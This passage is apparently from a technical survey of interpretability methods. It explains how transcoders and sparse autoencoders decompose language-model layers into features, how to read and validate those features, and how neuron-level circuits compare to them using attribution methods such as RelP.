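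Without the target, switching every feature off would minimise the loss. The target also determines which distinctions get their own features. If the layer writes the same vector for French and Belgian cities, one feature can represent both. Likewise, the loss doesn't favour separate features for two unrelated concepts if the layer responds to them identically and one encoder vector can detect both.

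### Why sparsity can pick out one decomposition

Many sets of decoder vectors can reproduce the same outputs, so accuracy alone doesn't determine the features. The pentagon from the previous section shows how sparsity can help. Suppose that a layer's output always lies along one of the pentagon's five directions. Four decoder vectors pointing right, left, up and down can reproduce every output exactly, and so can five vectors along the pentagon's directions. With the four axis vectors, one concept needs one active feature and the other four need two each, an average of 1.8. With the pentagon vectors, each concept needs one. The L1 penalty is also lower with the pentagon vectors, because for outputs of length 1 the activations add up to 1 instead of an average of 1.26.

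This works because each output came from a single direction. When concepts 1 and 3 are active together, the sparsest description wrongly uses feature 2 alone.

A theorem about sparse codes gives a condition under which this can't happen. The spark of a set of vectors is the smallest number of them that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states that if the spark is greater than 2k, no vector has two different descriptions that each use at most k vectors from the set. Subtracting one such description from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k vectors equal to zero, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2k. In the pentagon, any two directions are independent but any three are dependent, so the spark is 3. Descriptions with one active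 feature are therefore unique, but descriptions with two aren't guaranteed to be.

The theorem assumes the decoder vectors are known, but a transcoder has to learn them. *Position* (2025) explains that learning them depends on how the activations arise as well as on the vectors themselves. For example, if two concepts always occur together in the same proportion, no amount of data can separate their directions, and sparsity favours a single feature for both.

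Recent theorems about sparse autoencoders cover only special cases. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a proof by Cui and colleagues that an SAE recovers the true directions if the concepts are extremely sparse and no two directions have a positive dot product. Even the pentagon fails this condition, because its neighbouring directions have positive dot products. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can meet it, which would allow only mild superposition.

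Even with the right decoder vectors, finding the sparsest description of an output generally requires a search, but a transcoder's encoder computes its activations with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that such a nearly linear encoder is not expressive enough to find the solutions that the theory covers, and that researchers know little about whether trained SAEs satisfy the theory's conditions on the decoder vectors. Transcoders use the same kind of encoder, but compute activations from the layer's input instead of the output those activations describe. Sparsity is therefore a good reason to prefer some decompositions over others, but it does not guarantee that a trained transcoder has found the true one, or that a single true one exists.

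### How a transcoder differs from a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has the same two equations and usually the same penalty, but its target is its own input. Suppose we train one on the output of an MLP layer, y = MLP(x), and one of its features has encoder vector e. Before the ReLU, this feature computes

e · y + b = h_1 (e · v_1) + h_2 (e · v_2) + … + h_n (e · v_n) + b

Each h_i is a neuron's activation, so it is a nonlinear function of x. The SAE shows that the layer's output has a component in a certain direction, but tracing the cause back to the input still requires going through the neurons, possibly thousands of them. A transcoder feature applies a single ReLU to e · x + b, a linear function of the layer's input.

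Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP layer and another feature after it. A researcher who changes the first feature on one input may find that it helps activate the second. But the strength of this effect depends on which neurons are active on that input, so the experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames would have it in another sentence. Averaging over many inputs gives a general answer but doesn't explain any particular case.

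A transcoder requires a stronger assumption than an SAE. An SAE redescribes activations that the model has computed, while a transcoder replaces the computation, so we have to assume that it works the way the MLP does. Two functions can agree on the training text and still work differently. Transcoders are also less flexible, because each needs a particular component to imitate, whereas an SAE can be trained directly on the residual stream, as Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) note in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*.

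### Connections between features

With a transcoder for every MLP layer, we can calculate how much a feature in one layer contributes to a feature in a later one. Let feature j of the later layer have encoder vector e′_j. Before its ReLU, it computes e′_j · x′ + b′_j, where x′ is the vector entering the later layer. The residual stream is a sum, so x′ is the token's embedding plus everything that earlier attention and MLP layers have added. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the earlier MLP layer's share is e′_j · MLP(x). Replacing that layer with its transcoder gives

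e′_j · MLP(x) ≈ z_1 (d_1 · e′_j) + z_2 (d_2 · e′_j) + … + a constant

The contribution of feature i is therefore

z_i × (d_i · e′_j)

The activation z_i depends on the text, but the dot product d_i · e′_j is fixed by the trained weights. If the dot product is 0.5, feature i adds 2 to feature j's input on a token where z_i is 4, and nothing where feature i is inactive. If it is −0.5, feature i makes feature j less likely to fire when active. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) calls these dot products virtual weights because they act like weights between features but aren't stored in the model.

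The formula leaves out two things that depend on the input. Each layer first rescales its input by an amount that varies by token, which Dunefsky and colleagues treat as a measured constant. Features can also affect later tokens through attention. An attention head multiplies what it moves by a fixed matrix W_OV and an attention weight A, so the contribution along this path is A × z_i × (e′_j · W_OV d_i). Both papers take A as given, so the method shows what information a head moved from a token but not why it attended to that token.

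The same formula holds between neurons in plain MLP layers, with values and keys in place of decoder and encoder vectors. Linear connections are therefore an advantage of transcoders over SAEs, but not over plain neurons. Compared with plain neurons, transcoders have fewer non-zero terms, and each term is supposed to have a clear meaning. Transcoders have a further advantage in gated layers, where each neuron multiplies two projections of x, so earlier contributions don't simply add up to its activation. A transcoder feature still has only one encoder vector.

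A large virtual weight doesn't always mean that a connection matters. Millions of features share the same residual stream, and their vectors overlap by accident, so two features can have a strong connection and never be active together. Ameisen and colleagues checked about 150 million tokens and found many such pairs even among the largest one in a million weights. They therefore also rank connections by

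V_ij × (average of z_i z_j) / (average of z_j)

where V_ij is the virtual weight from feature i to feature j. This removes pairs that never fire together and made the strongest connections of a feature for naming games much easier to interpret. The ranking now depends on the text sample, however, and it handles inhibition badly, because a feature that successfully suppresses another is rarely active at the same time.

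### Choosing which features are active

The L1 penalty is easy to train with, but it penalises the strength of activations as well as their number. Suppose a feature with a decoder vector of length 1 should have activation a. If its learned activation z minimises (a − z)² + λz, then z = a − λ/2, which is too low by λ/2. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes this shrinkage as a general property of the penalty. Training can also evade the penalty by halving all the encoder weights and offsets and doubling the decoder vectors, which halves the penalty without changing the output or the number of active features. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, explain that training must therefore fix the length of the decoder vectors or include it in the penalty.

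They also point out that with ReLU, as in the pentagon, an offset negative enough to remove the false activations caused by interference also weakens the true ones. Two newer activation functions separate whether a feature is active from how strong it is. TopK keeps the k largest inputs and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU keeps an input unchanged if it exceeds a threshold θ, which is learned separately for each feature during training. The table applies each rule to three invented tokens and four features, where every value below 0.5 is interference.

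| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5, 3, 0.4, 0.2 | 5, 4, 3, 0.2 | 5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 |
| ReLU, offset lowered by 0.5 | 4.5, 2.5, 0, 0 | 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 0 | 4.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 5, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied to SAEs, needs no penalty because the researcher chooses L0 directly. But every token gets the same number of features, so the rule drops a real activation on token 2 and keeps a false one on token 3. Whether a feature is active also depends on the other features' values, not only on its own encoder vector. And a feature that never makes the top k receives no training signal and stays "dead". An additional loss that trains dead features to predict the remaining error revives almost all of them. TopK transcoders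 now exist for fairly large models. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained them for the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 32 GPUs.

JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary by token, but it is harder to train. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise this number directly. For almost every token, a tiny change in a threshold changes neither the number of active features nor the output, so the ordinary gradient for the threshold is zero. They instead use tokens where a feature's input is very close to its threshold to estimate whether switching the feature off would add less error than the penalty it saves. If so, training raises the threshold.

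Evidence is mixed on whether JumpReLU or TopK is better. In SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU at least as accurate as TopK at the same L0. JumpReLU worked less well in the Qwen3-8B transcoders that Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained for *Cross-Layer TopK*. These ended with 452 active features per token instead of the intended 360, and 41% of their features were dead, compared with about 3% with TopK. The sparsity penalty differed from the one Rajamanoharan and colleagues used, and the result was sensitive to its strength, so the problem may come from the training recipe as much as from JumpReLU.

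Neither rule forces every feature to be rare. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that both rules produced some features active on more than a tenth of tokens, although these were fewer than 0.06% of the roughly 131,000 features in an SAE.

### Adding a linear path

A transcoder with only a few active features can imitate only a simple function of its input. As long as the same k features remain active, its output is a linear function of x with rank at most k, so it responds to changes in x along at most k independent directions. If k is 32 and x has 1,024 entries, small changes along at least 992 independent directions have no effect. The original layer has many more active neurons, so it can respond to changes along far more directions.

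Paulo and colleagues therefore add a matrix that connects input and output directly:

TC(x) = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

This "skip" connection handles the part of the layer's behaviour that is close to linear, so the features don't need to represent it. It reduced the transcoders' error while adding few parameters. In the Pythia-410M transcoder with 65,536 features, the matrix W_skip has about a million entries, compared with 134 million in the encoder and decoder.

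The drawback of the skip connection is that part of the layer's output no longer comes from sparse features. W_skip acts on every token, and Paulo and colleagues leave its analysis to future work. Researchers can still trace connections between features, since a fixed matrix only adds another linear path between them. But a concept can now pass through the layer without activating any feature there.

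### Features that write to several layers

When every layer has its own transcoder, similar features often appear in one layer after another. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", on which per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. One possible reason is that the residual stream grows as it passes through the model, so a model has to keep strengthening information that later layers will need. Their cross-layer transcoder lets one feature do this in every later layer:

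a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^{1→ℓ} a^1 + W_dec^{2→ℓ} a^2 + … + W_dec^{ℓ→ℓ} a^ℓ

Here a^ℓ contains the activations of the features that read from layer ℓ, and ŷ^ℓ is the prediction of that layer's MLP output. Each feature has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for its own layer and each later layer. The loss is the sum of the squared errors of all layers and a penalty for each feature proportional to tanh(c · |d_i| · a_i), where |d_i| is the norm of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty depends mostly on how many features are active and little on how strongly they activate. The virtual weight from one feature to another in a later layer uses the sum of the first feature's decoder vectors for all layers before that later layer.

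In the Copenhagen example, the chain collapsed into features in the first layer. In another comparison, Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, against 3.7 with the same number of per-layer features.

The main drawback of a cross-layer transcoder is its size. A model with L layers needs L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices instead of L, so Qwen3-8B, with 36 layers, needs 666. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and about a billion parameters. By the formula above, the transcoder's decoders alone have about 18 billion parameters. Training took 17 hours on eight GPUs, and the stored activations filled about 20 terabytes before compression. Ameisen and colleagues argue that the added size is worthwhile because cross-layer transcoders need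 fewer features and did at least as well as per-layer ones with the same training compute.

Cross-layer transcoders also make it harder to tell which layer does what. Zhuo and colleagues let features from all layers compete for a shared total of 360 active features per token. On average, 14.4 of these were in layer 16, whose output was among the hardest to predict, but only 0.9 were in the last layer, because features from earlier layers already supplied much of its output. The number of active features in a layer is therefore a poor measure of how much that layer computes. Similarly, in the Copenhagen example, the per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder did not. If the model does work that way, the cross-layer transcoder leaves out part of the mechanism.

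## Why a sparse feature with one meaning is easier to read

The argument for reading a transcoder's features instead of a layer's neurons has four premises:

1. A layer's units can be active in far too many combinations to study, so a researcher has to interpret the units one at a time.
2. An active unit shows which concept the model is representing only if the tokens that activate it have one concept in common.
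3. Interpreting units one at a time is practical only if few of them are active on each token and each is active on few tokens.
4. Transcoder features meet these conditions better than neurons do.

If all four are true, a researcher can learn more about a layer from its transcoder's features than from its neurons, for the same effort.

### What an active unit reveals

As an invented example, suppose a researcher runs a model over a million tokens. Five unrelated concepts, A to E, are each present on 1,000 of them, so a random token has a 0.1% chance of involving concept A. A neuron is active on all 5,000 of these tokens and on 195,000 others. A transcoder feature is active on 1,100 tokens, including 950 of the 1,000 where concept A is present.

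| Unit | Tokens where it is active | Of these, tokens with A | Probability of A when active | Share of A's tokens covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron, any activation | 200,000 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 100% |
| Neuron, strongest 5,000 activations | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 100% |
| Feature | 1,100 | 950 | 86% | 95% |

When the neuron fires, concept A is five times as likely as before, but its probability is still only 0.5%. It couldn't be higher whatever the other 195,000 tokens contained, because a unit that is active on 200 times as many tokens as a concept can make that concept at most 0.5% likely. The second row shows the best case for the neuron, where only the five concepts cause its strongest activations. Ignoring the weaker activations then raises the probability to 20%, but the researcher still has five equally likely candidates.

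Bricken and colleagues found a real example, a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. That share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Even at the weakest activations, a token is almost 200 times as likely to be Arabic as in the training data overall, but assuming that it is Arabic would still be wrong three times out of four.

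The feature also misses some Arabic. In one sample, it didn't fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", and a different Arabic feature fired on exactly those. When the tokenizer splits a character into two tokens, the original feature typically fires only on the second, and another feature fires on the first. A researcher who wants to know everywhere the model represents Arabic script has to find several features.

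Some features miss much more. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 pieces of text that activate a feature and had it write 10 similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. In an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, they found 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Bad imitations don't seem to explain the low sensitivity. In a blind test, people rated 79% of the generated texts that didn't activate a feature as indistinguishable from texts that did, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

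Low sensitivity is uncommon among these features, but Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled, because the rest were too rare or stopped firing when the text was shortened. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs became wider. The lower a feature's sensitivity, the less we can infer when it doesn't fire. In the invented example, the probability of concept A drops from 0.1% to 0.005% when the feature doesn't fire. If the feature covered only 20% of the concept's tokens, the probability would drop only to 0.08%, which is almost no evidence that the concept is absent.

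The sparsity penalty causes some of these gaps. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* proves, for an idealised SAE, that an optimal solution never contains a feature that is active only when another one is. So it can't have both a feature that fires on every dog and one that fires only on labradors. Either the dog feature splits into features for different breeds, or it stops firing on labradors. The proof doesn't cover transcoders, but Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar in a cross-layer transcoder for Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

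### What sparsity and a single meaning each contribute

Sparsity reduces the number of units that a researcher has to consider on each token. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and on average 235 of them are active on a token. That is still a lot of features to read, but the average feature is active on only about eight tokens in a million.

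Sparsity also makes it easier to find out what a unit responds to. Suppose a researcher draws 100 random examples from the 200,000 tokens that activate the neuron in the invented example. The sample has a 61% chance of missing concept A entirely and less than a 1% chance of including all five concepts. But 20 random examples of the feature are enough to make its main meaning obvious, and they have a 95% chance of including at least one of its 150 exceptions.

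A sparse neuron with several meanings is easy to inspect, but its individual activations are hard to interpret. If a neuron responds to five concepts, a researcher could probably list most of them from 20 of its strongest activations. But each time the neuron fires, they would have to work out which of the five is responsible. If 20 such neurons were active on a token, there would be 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, ways to choose one meaning for each.

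A researcher could rule out most of a neuron's possible meanings by looking at the text, but this assumes that the model represents what the researcher sees there, which is what the activation was supposed to show. For example, if a neuron responds to Korean and to HTTP requests, and the text is Korean, the researcher has to assume that the model is representing Korean. This method also doesn't work for concepts that aren't visible in the text, such as a word the model is about to produce.

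When a unit has a single meaning, the researcher can label it once and reuse the label wherever the unit fires, without checking which other units are active. Ameisen and colleagues say the fundamental reason for wanting independently interpretable features is that nobody can think about all of them at once. But a single meaning would be much less useful without sparsity. If 3,000 monosemantic units were active on every token, the researcher would have to read 3,000 labels for each token, even if every label were correct.

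A feature's label is only reliable on the kind of text where someone has checked it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* applied an SAE trained on web text to program code. One feature that represented islands and beaches in the web text fired inside nested indentation in the code.

### How to read a feature

A researcher usually begins with the text that activates a feature most strongly and looks for what the examples have in common. This can go wrong even when the examples are clear. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder that is active on additions where one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, such as 36 + 59. They at first took it for a feature for sums that end in 5, which would also fire on 37 + 58, because a 5 always came next in the examples. They could correct the mistake by plotting the feature's activation on all 10,000 additions of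 two numbers from 0 to 99, but few concepts have such a complete set of test cases.

Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their top examples, so it is important to check weaker activations too. Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's activation range into equal intervals and sampled examples from each. Features matched their labels better in the higher intervals. They suggest that a feature could behave inconsistently at low activations if its direction is slightly off. Interference between concepts could have a similar effect. In their model, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, so errors at low activations matter less. Most of the Arabic feature's total activation comes from Arabic text, even though many of its weakest activations don't.

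A feature's weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on a sample of text. Each token in the model's vocabulary has an embedding, the vector that enters the first block. The dot product of this embedding with the feature's encoder vector measures how much the token directly raises the feature's activation. Dunefsky and colleagues call the list of these scores for all tokens a de-embedding. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". They concluded that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames. The label is a little too narrow, since "oglu" is a Turkish ending and "chenko" a Ukrainian one, but the tokens alone are enough to see that the feature concerns surnames.

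De-embeddings work best in the first layer, where features often respond to single tokens. In later layers, a researcher can use the connections between features to trace a feature back to first-layer features and then read their de-embeddings. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this by trying to identify randomly chosen features without seeing any of the text that activated them. One was feature 355 in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small. On a token where it fired strongly, they found contributions from:

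- first-layer features for semicolons, at the current token;
- a feature for years such as 1973 and 1967, at the token before;
- a feature connected to Eastern European and English surnames, one token earlier;
- a feature for an opening bracket, several tokens back.

They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in academic citations. When they looked at the text, the token turned out to be the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

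Multiplying a feature's decoder vector by the model's unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a score for each possible next token, shows which tokens the feature directly promotes or suppresses. For the Arabic feature, most tokens score near zero, and a small, separate group of high-scoring tokens consists of Arabic characters and the pieces used to build them. Training the SAE or transcoder doesn't involve the unembedding matrix, so promoted tokens that fit a feature's label are good evidence for that label. This method is most informative in late layers, because features in earlier layers often affect the output through other features.

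A feature can respond to one thing and promote another. Dunefsky and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should be higher than 37. The most important features in one late layer respond to years in a certain range and promote later years. A label based only on the input, such as "years around 1737", would omit that the feature promotes later years, which is what makes it useful for this task.

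Finally, a researcher can test the label on newly written text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes features that seemed to be about making bombs, based on examples from a public dataset. One of them also fired on code containing the word "bomb", on a bomb emoji, and on the username "bombayrocks", which activated it more strongly than any example in the dataset. The dataset didn't contain enough different uses of the word to reveal this.

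### Probing and discovery

Researchers who already know which concept they are looking for do not have to interpret units one at a time. A layer's dense activations can contain information about a concept even when no single neuron shows it, so researchers with labelled examples can train a probe on all the activations together.

*Position* reviews evidence that SAE features don't help detect concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features did not outperform those trained directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, even when there was little data or some labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four methods did better than an SAE, including asking a language model whether the concept was present.

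*Position* points out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. Transcoders have a similar limit. They compute their features from the layer's input, so those features can't contain more information about a concept than the input does.

But in all of these tasks, someone had already chosen the concept. *Position* argues that sparse features are more useful when researchers don't yet know which concept they are looking for, for example when they ask which concepts make people click on a headline, or what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. Nobody can train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of. Searching combinations of neurons isn't practical either. The three "social security" neurons identify the phrase together, but Gurnee and colleagues knew which phrase they were looking for, and a layer with 3,072 neurons has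 about 4.8 billion possible groups of three.

This distinction makes the argument for features narrower but more plausible. Features help researchers form hypotheses about what a model represents, but once a researcher has a concept to look for, a probe may detect it more accurately than a feature does.

A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, tries to discover concepts without separate units by replacing the learned list of features with ordinary English (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). One language model describes an activation vector, a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description, and training reduces the squared error. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions can mention concepts the researcher did not anticipate, and that nobody has to work out a label from examples.

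But the descriptions include false claims about the text the model has read, and further training doesn't make these less frequent. Both language models also first learn from summaries of the preceding text, so a plausible description could partly reflect what such summaries usually contain. Feature labels can be wrong too, but a label is a fixed claim about a fixed unit, which anyone can check on every token where that unit fires.

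### Dense features that mean something

Some features are active on a large fraction of tokens and still have a clear meaning. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied SAE features active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Some track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Others fire on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, or correlate with how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is. In one late layer, a fifth of the dense features promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter. The one for the letter R is active on 16% of tokens.

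These dense features are unlikely to be accidents of training. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned far fewer dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of sparser features didn't have this effect. But they have explained less than half of the dense features, and suspect that some are only noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

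One group of dense features seems to violate the assumption that a label holds wherever a feature fires. These features fire on long stretches of text about one topic, but the topic differs between texts. One pair separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues artificially increased such features and used a language model to judge whether the resulting text matched the feature's earlier examples. For the pairs with the strongest effects, the judgment was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The features may mark whatever topic is current, or they may have a constant meaning too abstract for anyone to have recognised.

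Dense SAE features often come in pairs with opposite directions, partly because SAE activations can't be negative. A quantity that varies in both directions therefore needs two features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* shows that when the data vary along a single direction, an optimal SAE uses one feature if the quantity is active less than half the time and two opposite features if it is active more often. A researcher who interprets only one feature of a pair misses how the quantity varies in the other direction.

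Anthropic did not find such pairs among the ten densest features of the 30-million-feature transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Six of the ten had plausible meanings, including commas, newlines, and places where a sentence could end. These dense features are surprising because, with so many features available, training could have split them into rarer ones. However, a researcher who knows that a "comma" feature is active knows little that they couldn't see in the text.

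### When inactive features matter

A short list of active features can leave out the reason for a model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. The "can't answer" features can become active when a question is about an invented person, Michael Batkin. They are inactive when the question is about Michael Jordan, which helps explain why the model answers.

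An inactive feature contributes exactly zero to the transcoder's output, so its contribution can't distinguish it from the millions of inactive features that are irrelevant to the question. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a familiar name and one with an unfamiliar name, and focusing on features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. This method requires some idea of which comparison to make, so it loses part of the advantage that features have over probes. They suggest making the search more automatic by switching off active features one at a time and recording which inactive features then become active.

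## The case for reading neurons directly

Reading features requires training a second network, and some researchers think neurons should be properly tested first. Ye and colleagues' benchmark scores suggest that neurons are about as interpretable as features. If so, they argue, the simpler method is preferable by Occam's razor.

Arora and colleagues note that neurons exist at every stage of a model's training, whereas learned features take extra computation at each stage. Neurons also can't be artefacts of a replacement network. Ye and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs produce interpretable features even for a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing.

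Unlike a learned replacement such as a transcoder, a layer's neurons introduce no error if a researcher keeps all of them, but that is too many to read. When Ye and colleagues kept only the 10 largest activations on each token in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, these accounted for 16% of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 64% for a transcoder. To make neurons practical, researchers need a better way to choose which ones to read.

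### The layer as a memory

The idea that neurons are readable is older than transcoders. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* compares an MLP layer to a neural memory, an earlier kind of network that stores pairs of vectors called keys and values. A neural memory compares its input with every key and returns a weighted average of the values, giving the most weight to the values whose keys match best. An MLP layer does nearly the same thing, but it uses its neurons' activations as the weights, and these don't have to add up to 1.

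If the comparison holds, each key should detect some recognisable pattern. To test this, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, sampled 10 neurons per layer, and collected the 25 texts that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the texts. A neuron in the first layer fired on text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 13 on text ending in a range of times, and one in layer 16 on text about television shows. In general, neurons in lower layers responded to particular words and those in upper layers to topics.

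They also checked whether a neuron's value promotes the word that tends to follow the neuron's pattern. For each neuron, they compared the token its value promotes most with the actual next token in the text that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, but in the upper layers they matched for up to 3.5% of neurons. That is a small percentage, but random guessing would match only 0.0004% of the time. The test is also strict, since a value that promotes several plausible words can easily fail it.

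These results support reading neurons, but not reading each one as a single concept. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. Some of those patterns may be related, but the students saw only the strongest activations, where neurons tend to look most consistent. A layer also adds its neurons' contributions together, and in at least 68% of cases, the token that the combined output promoted most was not the top token of any neuron in that layer. Transcoder features are added together too, so their contributions could have the same problem.

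### Subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues choose neurons by their effect on a particular behaviour. They look for a circuit, a small set of units that is enough to preserve the behaviour when all the others stop responding to the input.

Their main test uses a benchmark by Marks and colleagues in which a model has to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Each sentence is paired with a counterfactual version whose subject has the opposite number ("The secretary near the cars"). The benchmark has four sentence templates, some with a relative clause between the subject and verb. For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to choose the neurons and 40 other pairs to test them.

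The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Let m be the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences. To test a circuit C, Arora and colleagues fix every neuron outside it at its average activation over a dataset and measure m again. Write m(C) for the result, m(M) for the whole model, m(∅) for the model with all neurons fixed, and m(M∖C) for the model with only the circuit's own neurons fixed. Then

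Faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Suppose m is 4 for the whole model and 0 with all neurons fixed. If a circuit alone reaches 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit still reaches 0.4, its completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Completeness is necessary because a model may do the same job in two places, and a circuit that includes only one of them can be sufficient on its own.

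Nobody can test every possible set of neurons, so Arora and colleagues estimate each neuron's effect on m, which they call its attribution, and keep the neurons with the highest scores. They first used integrated gradients, a method that moves a neuron's activation in steps from its counterfactual value to its original one and averages the gradient of m along the way. The circuits of neurons they found this way were, as mentioned earlier, about a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

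A better attribution method, RelP, closed this remaining gap. With it, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. That figure counts a neuron separately at each token position, while Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons in total.

### How RelP estimates a neuron's effect

The most direct way to measure a neuron's effect is activation patching, which replaces its activation with the one from the counterfactual sentence and runs the model again. This takes a separate run for every neuron. Attribution patching approximates the effect by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient of m, so a single backward pass is enough for all the neurons. But a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change, and in a deep model it can poorly predict the effect of a large one.

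In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) measured how poorly attribution patching can approximate real patching. They used 100 pairs of prompts in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, and the model has to name the recipient. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

Applied to neurons, RelP works as follows:

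1. Run the model on the original and the counterfactual sentence, and record every activation.
2. For the backward pass on the original sentence, treat each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number. Normalisation keeps the divisor it used in that run, and attention keeps its attention weights. SiLU, the nonlinearity in the gate, multiplies its input by a fraction between 0 and 1, and RelP freezes that fraction.
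3. Wherever a gated layer multiplies two projections together, halve the gradient.
4. Run one backward pass to find the slope s_i, which is how much m changes per unit of neuron i's activation under these rules.
5. Score the neuron as (h_i − h_i′) × s_i, where h_i is its activation on the original sentence and h_i′ its activation on the counterfactual one.

Freezing the fraction in SiLU matters because the ordinary gradient can be misleading. SiLU reaches its lowest value, −0.28, at an input of about −1.28. The gradient there is zero, so attribution patching assigns zero effect to everything feeding into the gate. RelP instead uses the fraction 0.22, since 0.22 × −1.28 = −0.28, and passes some of the credit back to those inputs.

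The halving in step 3 corrects for counting the same activation twice. In the earlier example, a gated neuron with g = 3 and u = 2 has an activation of 0.95 × 3 × 2 = 5.7. Multiplying each input by its gradient assigns 5.7 to g and another 5.7 to u, which is twice the activation we wanted to divide between them. Without the correction, a path through ten gated layers would receive about a thousand times too much credit.

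These rules are approximations, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that someone has to choose suitable ones for each architecture. But Arora and colleagues use them only to rank neurons. They measure faithfulness and completeness on the original model, so a bad approximation would produce a worse circuit without inflating its scores.

### Why earlier studies found neurons dense

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look far worse than SAE features. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated a comparison by Marks and colleagues on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. About 100 SAE features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas roughly 1,500 "neurons" were needed to account for half. RelP made the neuron circuits more faithful than integrated gradients did, but the gap remained.

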